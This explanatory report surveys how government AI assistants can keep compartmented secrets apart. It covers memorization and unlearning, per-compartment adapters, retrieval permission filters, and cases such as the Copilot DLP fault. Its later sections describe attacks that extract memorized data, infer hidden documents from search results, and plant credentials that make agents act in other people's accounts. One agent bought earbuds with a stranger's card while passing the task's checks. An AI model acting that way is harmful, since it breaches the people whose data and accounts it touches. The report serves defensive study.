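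A contract dispute led the Pentagon to replace Claude on these networks, and Undersecretary Emil Michael said in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. A network's classification level does not depend on which model it uses, but any protection that relied on Claude's training or on instructions written for Claude would need to be tested again on the replacement models.

US intelligence agencies have taken a similar approach. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for them. The model could read files there but not learn from them, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency agreed to buy an isolated cloud with AI services from Google for the alliance's analysis and training center in Poland. Neither announcement explained how the system would separate users with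 the same clearance.

### ISOO Notice 2026-01

Under the Information Security Oversight Office's notice of March 30, 2026, agency staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled" or connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The ban also covers systems connected to environments that lack the necessary accreditation. Read literally, this last part also bans systems connected to environments that do meet the standards for CUI, which is surely the reverse of what the office intended.

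"Internet-enabled" is harder to interpret because the notice doesn't define it. GenAI.mil handles CUI and also offers "secure web grounding", according to CDO Magazine, which means it can base answers on web pages. The Pentagon presumably regards a controlled search service as different from an open Internet connection. On a strict reading of the notice, though, staff should not be entering CUI into GenAI.mil at all.

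The office also sorts AI systems into three categories. An open system takes in new information and may change its behavior as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system stays the same until its administrators change it. Examples include "pre-trained models with no updates". An asymmetric system takes in outside information but does not pass on what its users provide. The description of closed systems fits older software better than it fits language models.

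| Feature of a closed system, according to ISOO | A language model with fixed weights |
|---|---|
| It does not learn from its environment | True of the weights, but saved conversations can change later answers |
| Identical inputs give consistent outputs | True only if the software removes random choices and controls small numerical differences |
| People can largely know the output in advance | False in general; they have to run the model to find out |
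| It uses only data from its creation or deployment | False once users upload documents or the software retrieves them |

A fully deterministic model could still leak. It could, for example, give the Iraq analyst the names of sources in Asia every time the analyst asked. Determinism helps testers reproduce a failure, but confidentiality depends on what the model can read and who receives its answers.

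Most government assistants that search documents come closest to the asymmetric category. The office's definition requires that user information go no further than "your session or control boundary established by the system's administrator". If the boundary is the session, one analyst's documents stay out of another's answers, but if it is the whole TOP SECRET network, the assistant could pass them to anyone there and still fit the definition. Web search also complicates the category, because a query that quotes a user's document sends part of that document outside the boundary.

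The office attaches no rules to the categories and offers them as background for discussions among an agency's information officers, security staff and classification managers. Need-to-know still applies, but the notice prescribes no method for separating users of the same accredited system.

### Duplicated systems and copied data

Every network needs its own servers, software and staff, and a new model needs separate approval on each one. Three models on three networks make nine installations to maintain. OpenAI had expected the unclassified version of ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July, but it arrived nearly two months late. Users on classified networks may wait even longer for new models. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told the September conference that the department did not have enough computing capacity and should choose models of the right size for each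 job.

Copying data upward also creates problems. When someone corrects an unclassified database, the copies on the SECRET and TOP SECRET networks stay wrong until the next transfer. If an analyst uses the TOP SECRET assistant to summarize public documents, colleagues on lower networks may be unable to read the summary until someone has reviewed it. Upward copying also concentrates information, because a TOP SECRET assistant may have access to copies of material from every lower level as well as the most sensitive reports. Separate installations do not limit which parts of that collection each user of the TOP SECRET network can see.

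Separate installations enforce classification levels without relying on the model to refuse. This fits the military's request for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which appears in Pentagon records that Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Given that request, the military is probably not counting on refusals to enforce need-to-know.

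### Public evidence of testing

Officials have described months of security tests on GenAI.mil and named the agencies that took part, but the public accounts omit the results, including the number of attempted break-ins, the weaknesses found and how often one user could obtain another's data. The Army memo on its command prototype, which reached the public through the press, is more informative than any of these accounts. A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels but declined to discuss their architecture.

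In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) also complained that the department had given neither Congress nor the public "any meaningful details" of its testing and safeguards. She asked for the contracts and for information about autonomous weapons, surveillance and the accuracy of different models, but did not ask about leaks between cleared users.

The people responsible also became harder to identify during 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and cut the website's list of leaders to two. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven program.

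Keeping outsiders off a network would show little about whether an assistant enforces need-to-know. To measure that, testers would have to give two cleared users different permissions on the same network, then count how often the assistant gave one of them information from files that only the other was allowed to see. The Pentagon has not published such a test for any of its assistants, though it may have good reasons to keep the details of its defenses secret, and its unpublished tests may be thorough.

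## Keeping compartments apart in model weights

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train copies of their models in a data center approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, though in rare cases a company employee with the right clearance might see some of it. OpenAI and xAI were the most likely suppliers.

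Such a model might give more accurate and detailed answers when a situation resembles a past one that never became public. The secrets would probably not reach the public, because the trained copies would be for military use only. But Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned the magazine that if the whole department used one model, staff could get information from it that their clearances don't cover. The Iraq and Asia desks on one TOP SECRET network could get each other's information in the same way.

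### How training text becomes recoverable

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, and software adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Grammar and common knowledge are enough to predict many tokens, but not the name of a human source in a report. The model can get better at predicting that name only by storing something specific to the report. After enough adjustments, a user who types the words that come before the name may get the name back, which researchers call memorization.

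In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained small add-ons to four 7-billion-parameter models on ten passes through a collection of web pages. They then measured how well each model predicted the second half of a page from the first, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. With the right add-on, perplexity was between 1.4 and 2.9, so the models came close to reproducing the pages word for word.

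Individual facts are also recoverable. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 180 million parameters on 400 invented biographies, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. After about 25 passes through the data, it recalled all of them exactly, although this stage of training had changed only about 5% of the weights.

Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in the training data for each of 50 films. Typically, the trained model rated only about one in 270 million phrases of that length as more probable than the planted one. An intelligence archive may well repeat a source's name far more than 30 times. But models can also memorize text that appears only once. Earlier research cited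 in *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) extracted personal details that had appeared in a single training document, and larger models leaked more. The experiments described here used fairly small models, so they probably understate how much a current model would store from an agency's files.

A model can also leak information without quoting its training data. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that trains a model on its personnel files. An employee outside the personnel department might learn the pay policy from the model's paraphrase. In an agency, a model trained on the Asia desk's reports might similarly reveal what the desk was interested in.

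### Unlearning, filters and differential privacy

Training a model on a report slightly changes many of the model's weights, and training on other reports changes the same ones, so an agency can't delete a report from the weights as it would delete a file.

Unlearning methods try to remove selected material by training the model further. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested one that made models with 800 million parameters as uncertain as possible about text on a chosen subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Performance on the subject fell, but most of it returned after brief retraining on about half a million tokens of similar text. Models that had never seen the subject recovered much less from the same retraining, so the unlearned models had evidently kept much of the knowledge. This is a harsher test than most assistants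 would face, because ordinary users can't retrain them. Still, an agency could not certify that a secret was gone just because the model had stopped mentioning it.

Glukhov and colleagues proved that filtering answers has limits. Bhatt and colleagues add that commercial filters look for patterns such as account numbers and can't determine whether an answer draws on training data that the user isn't allowed to read.

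Differential privacy does come with a proof. It adds randomness to training so that no single record has much effect on the resulting model. If data sets D and D′ differ in one record, then for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A small ε means the finished model reveals little about any one record, but a compartment consists of many related records. For a group of k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). If ε is 1 and a source appears in 100 reports, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, which makes the guarantee worthless. According to Bhatt and colleagues, making ε small enough to protect the whole group would leave the model too poor to use. Alabdulkareem and colleagues also object that differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general trends. In a restricted collection, the trends may be secret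 too.

### Serving only users entitled to all the training data

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a rule that doesn't depend on how much a model memorizes. If a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further) on a collection of sensitive documents, it may give the model only to users who are authorized to read every document in the collection. This is the join rule for weights, written with lists of readers instead of labels. The proof is that these users could already read anything the model reveals about the collection. Facts that are restricted only in combination are an exception.

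The "participant-aware" part of the proposal extends the rule to everyone involved in an exchange. If Alice uses an assistant to write to Bob, Bob must also be authorized for everything the model was trained on and everything the software retrieved. So the Iraq analyst could use a model trained on the IRAQ compartment for private notes, but not to draft an email to someone outside the compartment, which a check on the analyst's permissions alone would allow.

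An organization then has to decide which documents and users to group together. Bhatt and colleagues draw documents and users as two sets of points and connect each user to every document that user may read. A safe choice is a biclique, a group of users and documents in which every user is connected to every document. A model trained on more documents can usually serve fewer users.

One way to choose is to pick the biclique with the most connections. Suppose three desks can all read 10,000 general reports, and one of them, the Iraq desk, can also read 40,000 of its own. A model for all three desks has 30,000 connections, while a model for the Iraq desk alone has 50,000. An agency using this method would therefore build the Iraq model and leave the other two desks with nothing, which may not be what it wanted.

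Finding the largest biclique is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bhatt and colleagues instead start from each existing access list, collect all the documents open to everyone on it, and add any other users who can read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that fine-tunes models on a customer's files.

The rule is awkward when permissions change. A user who loses access to one training document must also lose access to the whole model, unless the agency retrains it without that document. Because a user's need-to-know can end when a task does, a model trained on many projects might lose users every week.

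### A separate model for every set of permissions

The most direct way to follow the rule is to train one model for each set of compartments that users hold. With n compartments there are up to 2ⁿ sets, and each compartment is in half of them, so an agency with ten compartments might have to train 512 models on each report. It would need fewer models than it has users, though, because many users share the same permissions.

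Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tried a version called Union that reduces computing by training a small add-on, instead of a full model, for each combination in use. Union gave the best answers of their three designs but took much more computing to train than the other two, because the same data went into many add-ons. The researchers expect real organizations to need far fewer than 2ⁿ combinations.

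Dividing the data also leaves each model with less to learn from. Segal and colleagues treated ten kinds of recipe as ten access levels. Separate models for each kind had an average perplexity (lower is better) of 27.9 on new recipes, compared with 15.6 for one model trained on all the data. For reviews of 50 films, the figures were 54.2 and 41.6. Segal and colleagues used a 2018 model with 117 million parameters. A modern model already writes fluent general prose, so dividing the data would probably harm its performance less.

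### One adapter per compartment

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adds to a base model while leaving the base unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An agency could train one adapter on the IRAQ compartment and another on CHINA, and have its server attach only the ones each user is entitled to. It would need n adapters for n compartments, rather than one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

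Jayaraman and colleagues define such a system as correct if every answer comes only from general weights and from weights changed by data the user may access. Their proof works because each record trains only adapters assigned to its compartment, the server activates only permitted adapters, and users can't alter their own credentials. If the base model's training data was public, rewriting a China report would not change any of the weights used to answer the Iraq analyst. This is noninterference for training data, and it holds however the analyst phrases the question. It requires correct labels on the training data and a secure server.

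AdapterSwap follows this design and uses a selector to pick the permitted adapter most relevant to a question. Fleshman and colleagues trained it on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access category. The table gives the perplexity on the second halves of those pages, and the last column gives the results when the software averaged two adapters.

| Base model | Best-ranked adapter, all available | Best-ranked adapter, correct one withheld | Two best-ranked adapters averaged |
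|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the correct adapter made the pages much harder to predict, as it should. For three of the four models, averaging two adapters made the pages even harder to predict, even though the correct adapter was usually one of the two. Fleshman and colleagues call the averaged results reasonable for every model except Gemma. That seems generous, since averaging removed most of the benefit of the training.

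The selector also weakens the proof a little, because its designers fitted it to sample pages from every category. Restricted pages could therefore influence which permitted adapter a user gets. Fitting a separate selector to each user's permitted data would prevent this, but it would again require one component per permission set.

Adapters do make removal easier. If an agency has to withdraw a report, it can retrain the one adapter that used it, which in these experiments had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model. When an analyst leaves a desk, the server can stop attaching that desk's adapter for their requests.

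### Questions that need two compartments

An analyst studying Chinese arms sales to Iraq may be entitled to both compartments and need a single answer that draws on both. Adapters perform worst on such requests. When Jayaraman and colleagues averaged the effects of several adapters as the model ran, they found "catastrophic performance degradation beyond two domains". Merging the adapters' weights beforehand worked better, but quality still fell as the number of adapters grew.

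SecureLLM, by Alabdulkareem and colleagues at MIT and the US Space Force, focuses on this problem. They trained one adapter on each of three databases and asked the combined system to turn English questions into database queries. Some questions required joining tables from two or three databases, which no adapter had seen together. Their best method gives each possible next token the highest score it received with any permitted adapter. This requires running the model once per adapter, so an analyst with ten compartments would need ten runs.

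Each query's score was the number of edits needed to correct it, divided by the size of the correct query. The secure method averaged 0.21, while two earlier ways of combining adapters averaged 0.78 and 1.88. An insecure model trained on all three databases, but on no questions that joined them, averaged 0.35. On questions that ChatGPT rephrased, the secure method scored 0.30 and the insecure model 0.28.

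Alabdulkareem and colleagues conclude that separate adapters work almost as well as joint training. The comparison is fair, but the insecure model did very poorly on the joined questions, getting at most 3.3% of the rephrased ones exactly right. The secure method scored between 0.2 and 0.4 on these questions. Even an insecure model trained on joined questions got only 21% to 29% right where it scored 0.2, so most of the secure system's joined queries were probably wrong. The base model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A stronger one would do better, but that doesn't guarantee that the adapters will combine well.

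### Experts and removable modules

*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a design for NATO's classification levels. It uses a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each input to some of several smaller networks. Each pairing of a role with a level would have its own expert, so four roles, such as accounting and IT, and five levels, counting "not classified", would require 20 experts. The router would give a score of zero to any expert the user may not consult.

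They ran no experiments, so the loss in quality is unknown. The security depends on whether training on restricted documents changes only the expert assigned to them. In many mixture-of-experts models, the experts share other layers, and if restricted documents change those layers or the router, turning off an expert doesn't remove all of the documents' influence. A user with two roles would also need answers from at least two experts, which raises the same problem as combining adapters.

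Roland and colleagues build the separation into a model's original training. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to the layers of an ordinary model. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module, and the server can switch that module off for users who shouldn't have it. In their main experiments, one training run produced five versions of a model with a fifth of the computing needed to train them separately.

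GRAM's predictions remained good in a test on children's stories. The test compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything, and scored it by the fraction of the ordinary model's training that would have produced equally good predictions. GRAM averaged 0.95 on subjects it was meant to keep, and separately trained models averaged 0.96. On one subject that both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models 0.65. These scores are well above zero because general English helps with any story, so a score of this kind can't show that one particular secret is absent.

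GRAM's modules also combined better than adapters. With all the modules on, performance on virology stayed about the same, whereas adding several adapters together lowered it. GRAM also worked better with missing labels. When Roland and colleagues removed half of them, it scored 0.60 on subjects it was meant to lack, compared with 0.85 for both adapters and separate models.

But GRAM does not satisfy the Microsoft rule. In the 800-million-parameter experiments, restricted text had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights as well as its own module, so every user's answers depend to some extent on every subject. Setting that chance to zero would not quite fix this, because training also switches on a random restricted module during some batches of general text, and the module then affects how the shared weights change. Adapters on a base trained only on general text avoid both problems,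 and they did about as well as GRAM when a user needed just one subject. An agency would have to choose between adapters, which come with a proof, and GRAM's modules, which combine better but are supported only by test results.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against dividing up weights at all, on the grounds that privileged knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general ability without damaging the model. The failure of unlearning supports this argument for models that have already mixed the two. The argument is less convincing for material that training kept separate from the start, although Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible where subjects overlap heavily.

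### Weights rearranged by a key

El Feghali and colleagues store restricted knowledge in the same weights that everyone uses and make it accessible through a secret key. The key is a list of swaps between parts of the model in one layer and matching parts in another, which together move about 5% of the weights. Without the key, the model behaves like an ordinary public model. Training first prepares both arrangements together, then teaches the restricted material only to the rearranged version while penalizing changes to the public version's behavior.

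After the 180-million-parameter model had learned the 400 biographies, the version with the key recalled all of them and the public version recalled none. Applying up to 90% of the correct swaps revealed almost nothing. Retraining the public version on half the biographies didn't make it recall the other half, even after 100 passes. Preparing the second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the original training, and the public version needed about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

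These are test results, and El Feghali and colleagues say they offer no cryptographic proof. Restricted training changes weights that the public version also uses, in different positions, so the design breaks the Microsoft rule. A simple test of weight sizes could also partly identify which weights the key moves, though not where it moves them. In an experiment with three keys, each tier included everything in the tiers below, which suits the levels CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET better than the compartments IRAQ and CHINA.

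The method is meant for models whose weights anyone can download. On a classified network, users never handle the weights, and a server that can withhold a key can just as easily withhold an adapter. Keys might be more useful on a laptop that an enemy could capture, since the key for the smaller model is about 6 kilobytes and an equivalent adapter is about 3 megabytes.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses keys to choose among adapters that apply different disclosure policies. For instance, one adapter gives full answers and another masks personal details. The masking adapter satisfies the Microsoft rule only if its training text was already masked. Otherwise, its weights may still contain those details.

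### Limiting answers to what two models agree on

DOMBA, Segal and colleagues' method, uses restricted data to improve everyone's answers while limiting how much of that data the answers reveal. They divide the access levels into two groups and train a model on each. To serve users at a given level, they also train the other group's model on that level's documents. Both models then contain what these users may see, but any other secret should be in only one of them. The system is likely to generate a token only if both models give it a fairly high probability.

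DOMBA divides each token's probability in each of two models by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for all tokens. It then takes the smaller of the two results for each token and rescales them to add up to one. For example, if four names could complete a sentence about a source, a model trained on the secret might give the true name 97% and each of the others 1%. A second model, not trained on the secret, might give each name 25%. DOMBA would then give the true name 51% and each of the others 16%.

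The true name therefore stands out much less than in the first model's answer, but it is still the most likely of the four. A user who asked many times and counted the replies could identify it. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so the numbers would differ, but the example illustrates the theorem, which limits how far the combined model can favor a token compared with either original model. It does not guarantee that the secret has no effect. The limit depends on how much the two original models disagree overall, and Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining them could guarantee a lower one.

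Segal and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell real secrets from decoys, such as the names of actors who weren't in a film. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacker scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on films against DOMBA, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against an unprotected model. DOMBA's perplexity on new text was 16.9 for recipes and 42.5 for films, close to the unprotected model's 15.6 and 41.6 and far lower than that of separate models. DOMBA has to run two models for every answer, and Segal and colleagues did not test users with more than one access level.

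The protection also assumes that the two groups share no secrets. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can divide their documents this way because the documents cover many unrelated topics. Intelligence agencies may find it harder. If a source in Asia also reports on arms shipments to Iraq, the source's name could appear in both compartments' files. Putting the two compartments in different groups would then teach the name to both models, and DOMBA would treat it as common knowledge.

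## Filtering what the model reads

An agency can keep its reports out of a model's weights and still let an assistant use them through retrieval. If the software searches only documents the user may read, as in the systems German describes at US agencies, one model trained on public text can serve both the Iraq desk and the Asia desk.

### From question to context

Software first prepares a library of documents. It divides each document into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs and computes a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. An index stores the passages, the numbers and the access rules of the original documents. When a question arrives, the software should:

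1. authenticate the user, which means establishing who is asking;
2. fetch that person's current clearance, compartments and group memberships;
3. search for the passages closest in meaning to the question, but only among documents those permissions cover;
4. check the permissions on each selected passage again, then put the passages and the question into the context.

The model runs only after that. In Özgür and Uygun's proposed version for NATO, every user and every document has exactly one clearance level, each role has a list of documents, and the database applies both filters during the search. The second check, in step 4, follows a recommendation in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which points out that permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the text.

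Some libraries also link related records, so a search can move from a report to the people it mentions and then to other reports about those people. Any link may lead from a permitted record to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes Retrieval Pivot, a method that checks authorization at each link.

### Before the search or after it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to restrict a search, using the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Metadata filtering stores access rules with each passage and skips forbidden passages during the search. Namespace separation gives each group of documents its own index. Post-retrieval filtering searches everything, then discards forbidden passages before the model reads them.

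Post-retrieval filtering is the easiest method to build but the weakest, because the forbidden passage has already left the database and a single faulty filter is enough to let the model read it. Separate indexes give the strongest protection, but they duplicate documents and, like separate models, multiply with the number of permission combinations. The example system uses metadata filtering followed by a post-retrieval filter, and keeps the most restricted class in its own index.

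*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri that moved the permission check into the database engine. Leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The better argument for the database check is that a query can't return a row the engine has excluded.

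Waiting until the model has written its answer is even riskier, because the filter then has to recognize a secret in any wording. Glukhov and colleagues proved that it can't do so if the model uses a code the filter doesn't know. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a draft email that suggests meeting on May 7 because a project's revenue is $7 million. The model can also reveal a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) treats the presence of a stored fact in the context as something an observer may infer from routine answers. An assistant that has read about a planned raid might advise against visiting the city that week, and a filter that searches for the word "raid" would not block that answer.

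### The guarantee and what the index reveals

Text that never reaches the context can't leak from it. To put this precisely, write D for the library and D(u) for the documents in it that user u may read. If two libraries D and D′ contain the same documents for that user, the user should get any given answer with the same probability from both:

P(answer | D, u) = P(answer | D′, u) whenever D(u) = D′(u)

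This applies noninterference to the library instead of the training data. As with the training data, noninterference holds only if the labels and permissions are correct and the code applies them on every route into the context. The weights, stored notes and earlier conversation must also contain nothing the user isn't allowed to read.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a weaker property for stored memories, called scope-soundness, which requires the system to return only items the requester may see. A search can satisfy this and still reveal something about the rest of the library. Suppose the software picks the ten best-matching passages from all documents and then discards seven the analyst may not read. The analyst receives three passages instead of ten and can infer that seven restricted ones matched the question.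 The analyst might work out where the agency has sources by asking about one city after another.

Searching only permitted documents closes most of this gap, but restricted reports may still affect the order of permitted ones. This can happen because many search formulas give more weight to rare words, and some software counts words across the whole library to find which are rare. Response times may also vary with the hidden material. Error messages can also reveal information. In *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' memory, the review interface returns the same uninformative error whichever check fails, so a user who guesses a record's number doesn't learn which one it was. The index also holds copies of the passages, so an agency has to protect it as strictly as the documents.

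### Wrong lists, old copies and powerful accounts

A filter enforces existing permissions, including those nobody meant to grant. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had discovered it could let them read personnel documents and their chief executive's emails. Most likely, too many people already had access to those files. Few employees would have come across them before, because they would have had to know where to look, but an assistant that searches by meaning removes that need. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and say that organizations must find and correct the errors, which should be done before the assistant is deployed.

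Permissions copied into an index go out of date. If a project has 20,000 reports and each yields 50 passages, moving the project into a new compartment means changing a million index entries, and until the software finishes, people outside the compartment can still retrieve some of the passages. Looking up the user's groups at every question detects that an analyst has left the desk, but not that a report's own restrictions have changed. To detect that, the software has to check the original document's permissions before it releases a passage. Even this check won't remove text from a conversation that is already open, which is a form of the problem that troubled Bell and LaPadula.

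Splitting documents into passages can also cause leaks. A banner at the top of page 1 doesn't appear in a passage from page 12, so the software must copy the document's label to every passage. Unstructured, Raymond's company, converts material ranging from handwritten notes to unusual classified file formats, and a conversion that drops the label field could leave a whole report unmarked in the index. Where authors have marked individual paragraphs, software could show a user with SECRET clearance the SECRET paragraphs of a TOP SECRET report. That makes the library more useful, but a single wrong paragraph mark could then cause a leak.

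The account the assistant runs under may be the weak point. Programmers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has more authority than the person it serves and uses that authority on the person's behalf. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should authorize each action as it happens, based on the user and task behind it, rather than rely on a broad credential issued when the agent starts. If the Iraq analyst's assistant queries a personnel database, the database should apply the analyst's permissions.

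Margalit and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that they tested while it was running. Customers' data stayed separate, but within one customer's data, an agent could get a record by requesting it directly by its identifier, regardless of the limits on who could see it. The software identified the calling agent but did not use the result to restrict access. The operator fixed the fault during the study. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory, another memory tool, omitted a filter from a search function that several features used. In both tools, data that was protected on other routes could be reached through the one that lacked a check.

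### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

Microsoft's Copilot Chat answers questions from a user's own emails, files and meeting notes. Companies can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention (DLP) policies to stop Copilot from using them. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) describes a fault, discovered on January 21, 2026, in the chat's "work tab". Copilot was summarizing labeled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the labels and policies. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

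Microsoft blamed "a code issue" for letting Copilot pick up the items, according to an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). The inbox seems to have been unaffected, but sent replies often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot presumably read some incoming mail as well. Microsoft issued a service alert on February 3 that mentioned only "improperly summarizing email messages", and began rolling out a fix early that month. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that the alert went largely unnoticed until the press picked it up two weeks later. By then the fix had not reached every customer. Microsoft later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide, but it did not disclose how many organizations the fault had affected.

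Microsoft told the CyberGuy column, carried by WFMD, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Users had written the messages themselves and kept them in their own folders. The company conceded that Copilot should have excluded the messages.

Microsoft's reply is compatible with the criticism because whether a person may read an email is a separate permission from whether Copilot may process it. The reply is about the person, and nothing in the press accounts contradicts it, since an employee who asked for a summary got back their own words. The critics objected to the processing. A company may have good reasons to keep an AI system away from legal drafts that their author can read, and for about two weeks or more its instructions had no effect in those folders. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*,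 calls this a failure of policy enforcement, which seems fair. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is true only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings.

The fault therefore did not breach need-to-know. It is still a warning for agencies, because the code failed even though the labels and access lists were apparently correct. If a label decided which people could read a document, a filter that skipped two folders would expose the labelled documents in them to colleagues who were not allowed to read them.

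### Memory, caches and summaries

Text that reaches the context without a library search needs a separate check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helps a research group with crystallography. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared playbook, a feature that the Pentagon's version of Grok also offers. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished work, even though nobody attacked the system or opened a forbidden file.

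An assistant can carry information from one person's chat into another's. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, may put direct messages from different people into one session unless its owner configures stronger isolation. If one student tells it about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon, that may influence its answer when another student asks who is free on Friday.

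An assistant's memory of a single user can also carry information across a boundary, as when an analyst changes desks. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether stored facts about one part of a user's life intruded on 18 models' answers about another. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, for memories about education and questions about health.

It is easy to overlook cached answers, which software may store and reuse for similar questions to save computing. If an Asia analyst asks about sources in a certain city and the Iraq analyst then asks the same thing, the software may return the stored answer without searching, so the retrieval filter never runs. The software therefore has to match the permissions behind the stored answer as well as the question, or keep a separate cache for each user. Even when people with equal permissions share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that a colleague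 has already asked the question.

Summaries lose their markings much as passages do. If an assistant condenses ten reports into a note and saves it, the note needs the join of all ten labels, but its text may not mention its sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026) states the principle that writing information to shared memory may keep or narrow the set of people who can read it but must never silently widen it. To follow this principle, software has to record each note's sources. In a small test of the MemClaw service, Margalit and colleagues created 50 chains of notes, each derived from earlier ones through four steps, and the service traced all of them back to the right authors. If an agency withdraws a report, staff can also use such records to find the summaries that drew on it.

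### Experiments on leakage between users

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory containing 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. An agent then carried out tasks for one user at a time, such as buying something or sending money, and retrieved the five most relevant notes. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included someone else's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% depending on the search method, the wording and the number of notes, and only dividing the memory by user brought it to zero.

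The agents seldom used what they found in ordinary notes, and one model acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs. So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's. All seven models they tested used the planted login in at least 28 of 35 runs, and each model changed the victim's account in 4 to 15 runs. One agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed every check that the task's designers had written. Naming the owner of each login cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. So and colleagues recommend labelling logins with their owners as a second layer of protection behind access control. The case for access control is even stronger for secrets, because a person who reads a source's name has learned it whether or not the agent acts on it.

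*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measured what information passes between colleagues who share a system, using 265 scenarios about teams in hospitals, universities and other workplaces. Each fact is labelled with the people who may know it. When each user had a separate agent and the agents could consult one another, 10% to 34% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a colleague reached that colleague's agent in at least one of three runs, depending on the model. All eight models had strong instructions to protect privacy.

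Adding memory increased leaks. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the leak rate was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory, depending on the instructions, and 35.6% to 50.0% when the agents had both private and shared stores. Memory also helped the agents gather the facts they needed, so designers have a reason to keep it. In a separate test, a single agent given all the data passed on 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task but 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant. This is a problem for need-to-know rules, because the forbidden report is often the one that would best answer the question. The scenarios are artificial, and human reviewers agreed with the labels about who may know what in only 80.6% of cases, so some of the counted leaks are debatable.

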